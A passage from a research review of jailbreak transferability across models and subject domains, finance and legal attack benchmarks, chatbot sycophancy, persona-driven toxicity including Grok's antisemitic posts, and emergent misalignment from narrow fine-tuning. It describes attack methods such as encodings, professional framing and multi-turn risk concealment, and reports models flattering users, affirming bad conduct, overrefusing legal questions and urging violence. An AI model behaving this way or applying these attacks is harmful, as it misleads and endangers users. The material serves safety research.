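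Even direct attacks on the preference-optimised models often failed. The three triggers built for Llama2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful replies by an average of 4 percentage points, and two of them never produced a harmful reply. Triggers also failed to transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. ToxSearch likewise found that it helped attackers little if the two models belonged to the same family.

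The results for transfer across subjects were very different. Meade and colleagues focused this test on models aligned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, including refusals. Without a trigger, these models refuse most harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of instructions that each model answered harmfully without a trigger, with two preference-optimised models at the top for comparison.

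| Model | AdvBench (mixed harms) | Hate speech | Controversial topics | Malicious intents | Questions from a safety dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Starling-7B-β | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| DistilLlama2-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Saferpaca-7B | 4 | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 |
| SelfAlign-7B | 0 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 35 | 9 |
| Koala-7B | 32 | 14.0 | 15 | 32 | 9 |

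Meade and colleagues took triggers found on the 25 AdvBench instructions and tested them on five other sets. One held 25 more AdvBench instructions. The other four came from new sources: 178 requests for hate speech, 40 on controversial topics such as immigration, 100 covering ten malicious intents such as tax fraud, and 100 questions from a safety dataset. On four fine-tuned models, the gain was higher on the unseen AdvBench instructions than on those used in the search. It was nearly the same on hate speech, controversial topics and malicious intents, and clearly lower, though not negligible, on the questions. Some of those questions are innocent, such as one about where the Dutch live, and an attack can gain little on them.

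The plain rates in the table vary by subject. Vicuna-7B, for example, answered 2.5% of the controversial requests harmfully but 35% of the malicious ones. The subject can thus greatly affect how often a model answers harmfully before an attack, but have much less effect on how much the attack raises that rate.

Across the four cells set out at the start, changing the model weakened the triggers much more than changing the domain did. If domain knowledge mattered most, changing the domain should have caused the larger loss. The hate-speech set is the most relevant to toxic replies, since a model that complies with its requests writes abuse. Triggers worked on that set even though the search included no hate-speech requests.

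This counts only partly against Ren and colleagues, whose claim is about unprompted abuse in chatbots without much safety training, while here the user asks for something harmful. AdvBench also mixes instructions on theft, drugs and malware, so the search had already averaged over several subjects before the trigger was tried on a new one. The researchers didn't run the stricter test of searching for a trigger on a single subject and trying it on the others. The instructions were all of similar length, and the scorer checked only whether a reply was harmful, not whether it was relevant to the request.

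### What could carry an attack from subject to subject

One possible explanation is that a model uses the same internal feature to refuse all kinds of harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in several open models depends on a single direction in the models' internal representations. Removing that direction made the models answer requests they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse even harmless ones.

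If a request for hate speech and a request for tax fraud both lead to refusal through that direction, a text that weakens it would get the model to comply with both, and the attacker wouldn't need to know anything about either subject. This would explain why the gains were so similar across the three sets, but it is an inference. Meade and colleagues looked only at replies, so their results don't show that the triggers acted on a refusal direction, or that every kind of harm shares one. A model could also have a common direction for most refusals and an additional safeguard for particular subjects.

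It also applies only to models that have learned to refuse, so it can't explain the triggers for GPT-2 and DialoGPT.

### Why some pairs of models share weaknesses

A shared direction inside one model is not evidence about a second model. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied what makes a jailbreak transfer between models. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten replies to each prompt from each of 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. A judge model scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. A prompt's strength on a model is its average score over the ten replies. It counts as a success if at least one of the ten scores 0.5 or higher, which is a generous standard for the attacker.

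To compare two models, Angell and colleagues took 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each prompt, the 100 others that lay closest to it in each model's representations. If *G* and *G′* are the two resulting sets of neighbour pairs, the similarity is

*m* = |*G* ∩ *G′*| / |*G* ∪ *G′*|

If two models each give 100 neighbours for a prompt and 60 appear in both sets, there are 140 different neighbours in all, so the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43.

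They then checked how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. Prediction was never weak between highly similar models, but it varied widely between less similar ones. The relation between similarity and prediction was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Because the prediction measure is based on ranking, it can be high even when few prompts succeed on the second model, as long as those few were among the strongest on the first.

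The correlation could have many causes, so Angell and colleagues also tried to change the similarity. They trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" from a different family, using only the teacher's replies to harmless prompts. They mixed in the student's own earlier refusals to preserve its safeguards. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to 59. In all three pairs, prompts that were strong against the student then worked better on the teacher, as did attacks optimised directly against the student. This is decent causal evidence, although imitation changes more than the representations, and the rise in transfer didn't closely follow the rise in similarity during training.

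### Text transfers more easily than internal changes

Where the attacker intervenes also matters. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks on the input, such as text, from attacks that alter a model's internal representations. It starts with a simple model with output *f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*), where φ(*x*) is the representation of *x* and *w* is a list of weights. A second model uses the representation *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and the weights *Q*ᵀ*w*, where *Q* is a rotation. The two rotations cancel, so both models give the same output for every input, and any change to the input has the same effect on both.

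Adding a change δ to the representation instead changes the first model's output by *w* · δ and the second's by *w* · *Q*δ. If the rotation is random, an attack designed for the first model is as likely to push the second model's output the wrong way as the right way. The average size of its effect on the second model is roughly √(2/(π*H*)) times its effect on the first, where *H* is the number of values in the representation. For *H* = 4,096, the ratio is about 1.2%.

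Experiments with real language models mostly gave the same result. Gupta and colleagues optimised "soft prompts", sequences of numbers that are fed directly into a model and don't correspond to words. These worked unreliably on the model they were optimised for and hardly ever on independently developed models. They did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, which differed only in fine-tuning and had almost identical representations.

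Text attacks did better, but not consistently. Gupta and colleagues found text triggers on pairs of models that handle both images and language. The success rate of a single trigger on the 14 other models ranged from 0% to 100%, and tended to be higher on those built on the same language model.

This is compatible with the findings of Angell and colleagues, even though they treat similar representations as the key to transferring *text* attacks. Their measure depends only on which prompts have neighbouring representations, and rotating the representations doesn't change that. Two models can therefore be similar enough for the same text to fool both, even if a change made directly to one model's representations wouldn't work in the other.

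In *SoK*, a review of jailbreak attacks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) object that most evaluations reduce an attack to its success rate and overlook whether it transfers to other models. They add that two attacks with similar rates may exploit quite different weaknesses. Most of the attacks they list rewrite whole prompts and need no access to a model's internals, so the results on optimised triggers may not hold for these attacks.

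### The rival explanation

A simpler explanation is that safety training fails to generalise. Developers train a model to refuse requests like those in its safety training data. A trigger or a bizarre framing makes a request look unlike any of them, so the model follows it as it would any other instruction.

If strange text works by taking a request outside the range of the safety training, it should work for hate speech and tax fraud alike. A shared refusal direction would explain this transfer across subjects equally well, so the domain results of Meade and colleagues can't show which explanation is right.

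Their other results fit the rival account quite well. They made DistilLlama2-7B by fine-tuning a base Llama 2 model on replies from Llama2-7B-Chat. The copy refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the original, on subjects from tax fraud to hate speech. But triggers overcame its refusals within the first few steps of the search, while the original resisted for far longer. The copy's refusals had generalised across subjects but not to odd-looking text. Preference optimisation seems to have made the original's refusals more robust, though the models differed in other ways as well.

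Angell and colleagues argue that safety training's failure to generalise can't fully explain why attacks transfer between models. Their student models never saw how the teacher handled a harmful request, so they couldn't have directly copied gaps in its safety training, yet attacks transferred better after the students imitated the teacher. The researchers attribute this to a deeper flaw in the models' representations. That conclusion seems stronger than the evidence, because similar representations could cause two models' safety training to fail on the same inputs. The two explanations would then describe different parts of one process.

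The results for DistilLlama2-7B also fit poorly with the similarity account. This model shares its starting point with Llama2-7B-Chat and was trained on that model's replies, so the two should be fairly similar. Triggers found on the copy were strong. But Meade and colleagues tried triggers from 21 sources, including the copy, on Llama2-7B-Chat and saw almost no transfer. They didn't measure similarity, and they took one reply per instruction while Angell and colleagues kept the best of ten, which may account for some of the disagreement. Most likely, similarity helps an attack work on a second model, but its success still depends largely on that model's own safety training. That training may cover some subjects better than others, in which case the subject would again affect whether an attack succeeds.

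## How specialist knowledge in a request changes the reply

If safety training covers some subjects better than others, it is likely to fall short in professional fields such as medicine, finance and law, because few of the people who write safety examples know the technical language. Researchers who test models in these fields usually look for harmful content rather than abuse, so their results can't settle whether Ren and colleagues are right about toxic replies. The results are still relevant to the broader idea that a model's knowledge of a domain determines how badly it behaves there.

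Specialist knowledge could lead to a harmful reply in two ways. A model may know a field well but not have learned which requests in it to refuse, in which case even a plainly worded harmful request would succeed. Or technical language may hide the purpose of a request that the model would refuse if it were plainly worded.

### Why safety training may miss a field

The theoretical argument comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Developers pretrain a model on a much larger and more varied body of text than they use for safety training, so the model acquires abilities for which it has learned no refusals. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation, and the earlier explanation of why bizarre triggers work is a version of the same argument.

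Wei and colleagues tested 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. GPT-4 answered 3% of the plain requests and Claude v1.3 answered none. When the researchers wrote the requests in a text encoding normally read by computers, GPT-4 answered 34% and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, still answered only 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding. The more capable models were more vulnerable here because they could read it. Wei and colleagues conclude that making models larger won't fix the problem, and that safety mechanisms may have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

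These models are no longer current, and the experiment tested encodings and odd formats, not professional fields. Extending the argument to rare technical knowledge is therefore an inference. If it holds, plain requests should succeed, because the model has no refusal for the attacker to get around. Success needn't keep rising as a subject becomes more obscure, because the model must also be able to answer. The model should be most vulnerable on subjects that are well documented in the pretraining text but missing from the safety examples.

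It is uncertain how far refusals generalise. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes safety training as prone to overfitting, where the model learns the particular patterns in its examples too closely. But Meade and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 that refused plain requests on subjects from tax fraud to hate speech.

Wei and colleagues' other explanation, competing objectives, fits the idea of cover better. Developers train a model to be both helpful and safe, and an attacker can word a request so that helping seems more important than safety. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* gives the example of claiming an educational or research purpose. A professional setting could provide the same kind of excuse.

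### Adding knowledge to a harmful prompt

In *Knowledge-to-Jailbreak*, Tu, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to measure what domain knowledge adds to an attack. They collected 12,974 harmful prompts from six existing datasets and paired each with a related Wikipedia passage. Annotators sorted the prompts into 13 domains, mostly subjects or professional fields, with one labelled "unknown". Tu and colleagues kept six rare domains out of training and used the others to fine-tune a generator that writes a harmful prompt when given a passage.

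The table compares the success rates, in percent, of three attacks on eight victim models: an existing prompt related to the passage, the same prompt with the passage added, and a new prompt from the generator.

| Victim model | Seven training domains: prompt alone | With passage | Generator | Six unseen domains: prompt alone | With passage | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-chat | 12 | 43 | 49 | 65 | 83 | 78 |
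| Llama2-13B-chat | 9 | 40 | 39 | 65 | 80 | 77 |
| LawChat-7B | 30 | 54 | 61 | 73 | 88 | 87 |
| FinanceChat-7B | 29 | 62 | 62 | 71 | 85 | 83 |
| Vicuna-7B | 91 | 94 | 86 | 95 | 95 | 93 |
| Mistral-7B | 61 | 75 | 71 | 80 | 90 | 92 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28 | 39 | 45 | 71 | 76 | 80 |
| GPT-4 | 29 | 31 | 39 | 74 | 80 | 76 |

In the training domains, adding a passage raised the success rate on Llama2-7B-chat from 12% to 43%, and the generator reached 49%. Adding a passage made almost no difference on GPT-4.

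"Success" in this table means only that the model answered. In law, the existing prompts succeeded 85% of the time on Llama2-7B-chat, but the replies had an average harm score of 0.1 out of 10. A model given a prompt with an encyclopaedia passage can discuss the passage without giving any harmful help, and this would still count as a success. The comparison also has no condition with an unrelated passage of the same length, so the extra text may have mattered more than the knowledge in it.

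Adding the passage raises the average harm score on Llama2-7B-chat from 0.5 to 3.9, but the scores may be unreliable. In the training domains, the generator's average was 4.0 or 4.1 on every victim model, although the share of prompts answered ranged from 39% to 86%. In computer science, one of the unseen domains, it was exactly 8.0 on all eight models. Models that refuse more often should have lower averages, unless the refusals were left out. The judge was a small Llama 2 model, and its scores may have depended more on the prompts than on the replies.

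Tu and colleagues take the results in unseen domains as evidence that the generator learned a general strategy. It reached 78% there on Llama2-7B-chat, but existing prompts reached 65% without any added knowledge, so the gain was 13 percentage points, compared with 37 in the training domains. The generator beat the simpler method of adding a passage on only two of the eight models, though its harm scores were higher on all eight.

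Mismatched generalisation could explain the high starting rate in the unseen domains, since safety training probably includes less about geography or management than about crime. But requests about geography may just be less harmful, so a model has less reason to refuse them.

The unseen test also has only 91 items, with at most 53 in any one domain. Tu and colleagues report a rate of 99% for geography on some models, which is impossible with so few items if each got one reply. The rates for single unseen domains are therefore best ignored.

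Two features of the larger dataset limit what it can show about specialist knowledge. About 70% of the prompts came from two domains, police and sociology, and only 1.9% came from law. The test set also seems to contain mostly prompts that had already worked. After adding passages to the prompts and rewording them, Tu and colleagues found 8,210 that drew harmful replies from Llama2-7B-chat. They report holding back a fifth of the data in each training domain. The test set's 1,718 items match a fifth of those 8,210 prompts, plus the unseen ones, much better than a fifth of all 12,974. If the test set was mostly drawn from prompts that had worked, the rates on Llama2-7B-chat with added knowledge are probably too high.

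In a separate test, human experts and the generator each wrote prompts from 100 passages about hazardous chemicals, a field almost absent from the training data. The two sets of prompts led to similar harm scores on most models. This suggests that a trained generator can work in a new field when a passage supplies the specialist knowledge, because the generator only has to learn how to turn information into a harmful request.

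### Technical wording without a jailbreak

In a larger and more recent study, *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) collected 11,279 harmful requests covering finance, healthcare, education, cybersecurity, law and public harm. They labelled each request "simple" or "complex" according to the expertise needed to write it. Their main results come from 1,239 manually checked requests, 47% of them complex, which they sent to 15 open models with up to 120 billion parameters.

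Without jailbreaks, the models gave harmful answers to an average of 50% of the complex requests and 39% of the simple ones. With jailbreaks, the gap was about 9 points, so technical wording helped attackers about as much with a jailbreak as without one.

Shukla and colleagues attribute the gap to jargon that hides the harmful intent while making a helpful answer seem appropriate. That is plausible, but the two groups of requests also differ in content, because only some of the complex requests are technical versions of simple ones. The complex group may contain more requests that are close to legitimate work, which a model would answer more often regardless of any disguise. Reporting results for only the matched pairs would give a better estimate of the effect of wording.

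Technical replies are also harder to judge. The judge model's verdicts matched the labels on about 95% of validation examples, but those examples came from two existing benchmarks, which Shukla and colleagues think lack technical depth. The judge may be less accurate on the complex requests, and its errors could go in either direction.

The high rate for simple requests matters as much as the gap between simple and specialist ones. If models answer 39% of harmful requests that need no expertise to write, much of the failure is unrelated to specialist knowledge.

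Shukla and colleagues also tuned general-purpose attacks on requests from five of the six areas and tested them on the sixth, leaving out each area in turn and using the same 15 victim models. The six versions of the attack had average success rates of 47% to 86%. Leaving out the target area changed these averages by at most about 6 percentage points from the standard test, so the attacker hardly needed examples from that area.

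The averages don't show how much success rates varied by field. The most successful version ranged only from 83.4% in healthcare to 88.4% in finance, but the weakest ranged from 31.3% in cybersecurity to 60.8% in finance. Finance had the highest rate in all six versions. When an attack works almost everywhere, its success rates can't differ much between fields, so a weaker attack may better show which fields a model protects least. Even so, the small loss on held-out areas agrees with the trigger results of Meade and colleagues, and both tests kept the victim models fixed.

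### General and finance-specific attacks

General attacks can thus succeed in a professional field, but an attack designed for that field might still do better. The most direct comparison comes from finance. In *Learning to Conceal Risk*, Cheng, Jin and colleagues (2025) compiled 522 harmful financial requests in six categories, including tax evasion, insider trading and money laundering, and used them to test nine general attacks and their own finance-specific attack on nine models. The finance-specific attack hides the risk of a request behind a professional framing over several turns.

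| Attack | Average success over nine models | Success on Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest general attack, by average | 26.71% | 0.19% |
| Strongest general attack, by average | 88.36% | 81.61% |
| Finance-specific attack, basic version | 93.19% | 71.07% |
| Finance-specific attack, full version | 95.00% | 78.54% |

An attacker would gain far more from choosing a good general method than from specialising. The full version of the finance-specific attack has the best average, but it beats the strongest general attack by less than 7 points, while the general attacks span about 62 points. On Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest general attack did better than either version of the finance-specific attack.

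Even the 7-point advantage may not come from financial knowledge. Cheng and colleagues used one judge model both to guide their attack and to score it, so the attack could adapt to that judge's errors. They also designed the attack and the test set together. Using the same attack on medical requests, or removing the financial framing while keeping everything else, would show how much of the advantage depends on the financial domain.

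General attacks also did well in Hou, Jiang and colleagues' *FinSafetyBench* (2026), which has 1,881 harmful requests in both English and Chinese. Most come from real court cases and practice questions for a professional finance examination. Across six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, the average success rate of three general attacks on English requests about financial crime ranged from 32% to 94%. Hou and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if their judge gave the reply the maximum score of 10.

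Without an attack, the five general-purpose models almost never gave such replies. This is only weak evidence against the prediction that plain requests should succeed in a poorly covered field, because before the test Hou and colleagues had kept only requests that one of the five, Qwen2.5-32B, consistently refused. That filter would have removed any request that exposed a gap in that model's refusals.

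They also found that the models were usually more vulnerable to requests about crimes than to requests for unethical conduct, such as putting an adviser's interests ahead of a client's. They suggest that models learn how to carry out financial crimes from the detailed descriptions in court records and regulators' reports. If so, domain knowledge is a cause of failure, which fits the expectation that models are more vulnerable on well-documented subjects. But the scoring may exaggerate the effect, because a model that knows more can write a more complete answer, which is more likely to get a 10.

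Two newer models, both since superseded, were tested on a smaller sample, and the pattern also reversed in one of them. GPT-5.1 failed on 35% of the requests about crime but on 67% of those about ethical violations, while DeepSeek-V3.2 failed on 89% and 71%. GPT-5.1 may have done worse on ethics because its safety training covers recognised crimes better than breaches of professional duty, but this is only a guess, since the test used 75 ethics requests and one attack.

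The English and Chinese versions of the requests ask for the same thing, so comparing them provides a further check. One attack on Llama 3 succeeded with 35% of the English crime requests and 79% of the Chinese ones. Since the subject and the required expertise were the same, the difference probably comes from weaker safety training in Chinese. This supports mismatched generalisation across languages, but doesn't show it across fields. Other models did worse in English, so the weaker language differs from model to model.

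### Law and medicine

In law, harmful requests can succeed without being disguised. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tests agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. Requests to forge a court order succeeded 15% to 50% of the time across all nine combinations of model and agent software, without a jailbreak. *DTap* attributes this to forged legal documents having the same form as real ones, which makes drafting them look like ordinary legal work.

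A model may also fail to identify an activity as illegal. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) found that GPT-4o, now an old model, helped with nearly half of illicit requests in both Chinese and US legal settings. Almost all the models identified the specific legal risk behind a request less than 60% of the time. In Cao, Zhu and colleagues' *SafeLawBench* (2025), 20 models averaged 68.8% on multiple-choice questions about safety from a legal perspective. These models could help with an activity but often failed to identify the rules governing it. More knowledge of those rules might have made them safer.

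*J&H* (2025) compares general and legal attacks, but it measures errors in legal reasoning rather than harmful content. Its attacks insert misleading material into a case that the model has to analyse. Material that used legal concepts misled models more than material that used ordinary ones, apparently because the models couldn't reliably distinguish similar legal concepts. A model with extra training on legal text resisted the attacks better, though not fully. Attackers need knowledge of the field to exploit confusion between its concepts, but may not need it if they only want to get past a refusal.

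Technical wording can hide a request's intent, but a professional setting does not always make a model more compliant. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that small models became more likely to refuse in a criminal-law context, to the point of overrefusal (refusing acceptable requests). Criminal lawyers deal with crime in their ordinary work, but its vocabulary resembles that of the harmful requests models learn to refuse, so professional wording can make an innocent request look suspicious.

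Medical benchmarks have focused on professional ethics. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) bases its multi-turn attacks in Japanese on 67 Japan Medical Association guidelines, on topics such as informed consent and end-of-life care. In its tests, many commercial models were both robust and helpful. *CARES* (2025) tests medical safety with adversarially reworded prompts, but leaves multi-turn attacks to future work.

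*TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,635 requests that violate professional codes of conduct: 911 in finance, 887 in law and 837 in medicine. Three experts in the relevant field had to agree on each request. The researchers sent the requests to 19 models without jailbreaks and scored the replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused reliably in all three fields, while several models fine-tuned for law or finance did worst. The purpose of the requests was plain, so disguise can't explain why the weaker models complied. But the strong general models were presumably trained on plenty of medical, financial and legal text too, and this knowledge didn't stop them from refusing.

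### A cause of failure or a cover for intent

The evidence suggests that specialist knowledge works more by making a harmful request look legitimate than by reaching a field where the model hasn't learned to refuse, at least for well-trained general models. These models can refuse an openly unethical request in a professional field, but the same kind of model may help when the request resembles legitimate work. Missing safety training is enough to explain the harmful replies of weaker models and some specialised ones.

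But specialist language disguises a harmful request only if the model fails to recognise the harm, and that also depends on domain knowledge. An experienced compliance officer would recognise a plan to evade tax even when it is described in professional language. A model that knows a field's techniques better than its rules will miss what the officer would notice. The weakness is an imbalance between knowledge of techniques and knowledge of rules, which Ren and colleagues' phrase doesn't distinguish.

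A cleaner test would vary wording and subject separately. Researchers could write harmful requests on familiar and specialist subjects, word each in both plain and technical language, and send all four combinations to the same model. Suppose plain requests succeed 5% of the time on familiar subjects and 8% on specialist ones, while technical wording raises both rates to about 30%. The wording would then account for nearly all of the increase. If plain requests on specialist subjects already succeeded 30% of the time, the safety training for those subjects would be at fault.

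Neither result would transfer easily to abusive replies. Technical language can hide the purpose of a request for dangerous instructions, and answering such a request takes expertise. Chatbots need no expertise to insult a user, and they usually do so without being asked. If technical language draws toxic replies at all, it probably does so as an unfamiliar or hostile-sounding cue, like the rare words that Si and colleagues suspected of triggering toxic replies from BlenderBot-small.

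## What produces toxic replies whatever the subject

A chatbot's abusive reply may have little to do with the subject of the conversation. The chatbot may be agreeing with a hostile user or playing a character described in its instructions, or the abuse may be a side effect of fine-tuning on something unrelated. Any of these could produce abuse about films as easily as about politics, so they are the main alternatives to domain knowledge as an explanation.

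### Siding with the user

The early evidence on agreement comes from *Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which had DialoGPT and GPT-3 each add a reply to 2,000 Reddit threads, half of them chosen because a classifier rated the last comment offensive. Crowd workers labelled which comments were offensive and whether each reply agreed with the earlier comments. Human Reddit users agreed with offensive comments 41.6% of the time and with safe comments 12.9%. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

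Baheti and colleagues suspect that people who dislike an offensive comment mostly ignore it, so those who do reply tend to agree with it. If so, a chatbot trained on the replies learns from a sample biased toward agreement, because people who stay silent add nothing to the training data. The same bias would arise with any subject on which people hold back from arguing, though the study doesn't break agreement down by subject.

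Two annotators later judged replies to 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment. The table gives the percentage of replies of each kind.

| Chatbot | Agrees | Disagrees | Neutral | Reply is offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 21.2 | 7.2 | 71.6 | 26.0 |
| BlenderBot (2.7 billion parameters) | 26.0 | 14.4 | 59.6 | 13.6 |
| DialoGPT fine-tuned on safe, neutral replies | 17.2 | 8.4 | 74.4 | 18.4 |

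BlenderBot was the least offensive and agreed the most. It agreed in 12 more threads than DialoGPT, which could be chance, and it also disagreed more often. But at least 12% of its replies agreed with an offensive comment without being offensive themselves. A toxicity classifier given only the reply would probably pass most of these, since BlenderBot often opened with a friendly phrase such as "I know right?".

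Making a chatbot more polite doesn't necessarily make it less likely to agree with offensive comments. When Baheti and colleagues fine-tuned DialoGPT only on safe replies, its rate of offensive replies fell from 29.6% to 16.0% by automatic scoring, but its rate of agreement with offensive comments rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. Agreement fell to 9.0% only when the fine-tuning replies were neutral as well as safe.

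Another reason current assistants agree with users is that developers train them partly on people's preferences between replies. *Social Sycophancy* (2025) found that preference datasets reward flattery. Researchers call excessive agreement sycophancy, and it led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, as *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) recounts. *Social Sycophancy* also tested eight models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When human raters had judged the behaviour inappropriate, the models still affirmed it in 42% of cases.

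Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Company You Keep*, got a much lower figure with messages that describe callous or manipulative behaviour and ask for approval. They wrote 64 scenarios, each at three levels of severity, and sent the 192 messages to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3-Next. A judge model classed 90.36% of the replies as corrective, 5.08% as ambivalent and 3.78% as reinforcing the behaviour. The rest were refusals. The two studies used different messages and different standards for approval, so the lower figure isn't evidence that sycophancy has declined.

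Qwen3-Next reinforced the user's behaviour in 23.44% of the mildest cases and in none of the most serious ones. This reverses the older pattern, in which offensive comments attracted more agreement than safe ones. Safety training probably explains the reversal, since it teaches models to recognise open wrongdoing but leaves them more likely to err in ambiguous cases.

Setting mattered less. Llama's reinforcement rate ranged from 2.38% for workplace scenarios to 5.56% for romantic ones, a difference of one or two replies with about 40 messages per setting. Qwen varied more, reaching 11.90% for the workplace, and Claude never reinforced the behaviour.

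A model may also soften its reply when it has recognised the problem. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' judgments of an opinion in isolation with their replies to a user who held it. Llama moved to partial agreement with the user on 46.8% of the opinions it had disagreed with in isolation, and GPT-5 moved to taking no position on 17.6% of those it had disagreed with. The models themselves treated many of these opinions as problematic, such as misinformation. Their knowledge of the subject was the same in both conditions, so something about addressing the user must have changed the answer.

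None of these replies is toxic in the strict sense, and there is less evidence about hateful statements. Aldayel and Alokaili (2025), in *EMBRACE*, labelled 570 exchanges from logs of real conversations with older models and found that the assistants agreed more often when the user's harmful opinion was explicit than when it was implied. Human experts were especially likely to disagree with explicit ones. But in a manual test of several assistants, *A Comparative Analysis of Ethical and Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025) found that almost all of them refused or strongly qualified blatantly hateful prompts. They did worse when the prejudice was presented as statistics or a logic puzzle, and one DeepSeek model endorsed stereotypes in a puzzle. The findings on explicit hatred may conflict because the logged models were older. In current assistants, the tendency to agree with users seems to explain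 weak or evasive answers to prejudice better than it explains outright abuse.

### Playing a character

An instruction to play a character can have a larger effect. In 2023, Deshpande and colleagues assigned personas to ChatGPT through its system parameter, where developers set standing instructions, and scored more than half a million of its outputs for toxicity. Toxicity rose up to sixfold, depending on the persona. That version of ChatGPT is long obsolete, so the size of the effect may not apply to current models.

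The study also found that ChatGPT directed about three times as much toxicity at some groups, including certain races, as at others, whichever persona it was playing. The persona seems to have affected how hostile the model was, while associations from training affected which groups it attacked.

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users of the social network X in public posts. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, it posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on 8 July 2025, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler".

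xAI blamed a code update that took effect at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. In the company's statement, quoted in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts*, the update had unexpectedly added "a set of deprecated instructions". It ran for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as describing the cause as "independent of the underlying language model".

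The instructions to Grok concerned tone rather than any subject. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, one told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another asked it to understand tone and context. Neither mentioned Jews, Hitler or politics in general, yet the posts that made the news were largely about Jews.

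If xAI's account is right, this one incident shows that a working assistant can become abusive within hours without further training. It doesn't show how often Grok's replies were abusive during those 16 hours, because news reports collect the worst posts and not a random sample. It also doesn't show that the same instructions would have the same effect on another model.

We also can't tell from the incident whether the instructions were the cause. Grok was drawing on extremist posts at the same time, so it may have been copying them as much as playing a character. Czopek (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, points out that xAI had already changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. To fix the problem, xAI removed the old code and restructured the whole system, so it's unclear which change mattered.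 The explanation also comes from xAI, which has an interest in blaming old code instead of its model. PolitiFact attributes Grok's repeated failures to both its training material and its instructions, and notes that Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted two months earlier.

### Fine-tuning that spreads beyond its subject

Unlike instructions, which apply only while they are in place, fine-tuning changes the model itself and can affect conversations unrelated to the training material. Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The training examples contained no abuse or opinions, yet the resulting model recommended violence as a way to make quick money, told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity. On eight selected questions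 unrelated to programming, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave an educational reason for wanting it. That copy did not become broadly misaligned. The professional field and the code were the same in both cases, so the harmful behaviour must have depended on what the code implied about the assistant writing it.

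Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then varied the subject of the training data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. They wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to the questions, fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each set, and tested each copy with 44 unrelated prompts.

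Training on bad advice in each of the eight fields caused a similar degree of misalignment, and training on correct advice caused none. For example, a model trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurd advice. Insecure code had a smaller effect, which Wang and colleagues attribute to how they generated the data.

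In a repeat of the experiment, the bad advice misaligned a version of GPT-4o without safety training about as much. Gaps in safety training may explain why a model answers a harmful request in a specialist field, but not this misalignment.

### A persona inside the model

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out why the effects of narrow training spread. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, and researchers interpret it by reading the texts that activate it most.

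They measured about 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 whose activity on the test prompts had grown most. They then shifted the original GPT-4o's activations in the direction of each selected feature. They ran further tests on the ten features that produced the most misalignment with at most 10% of answers incoherent.

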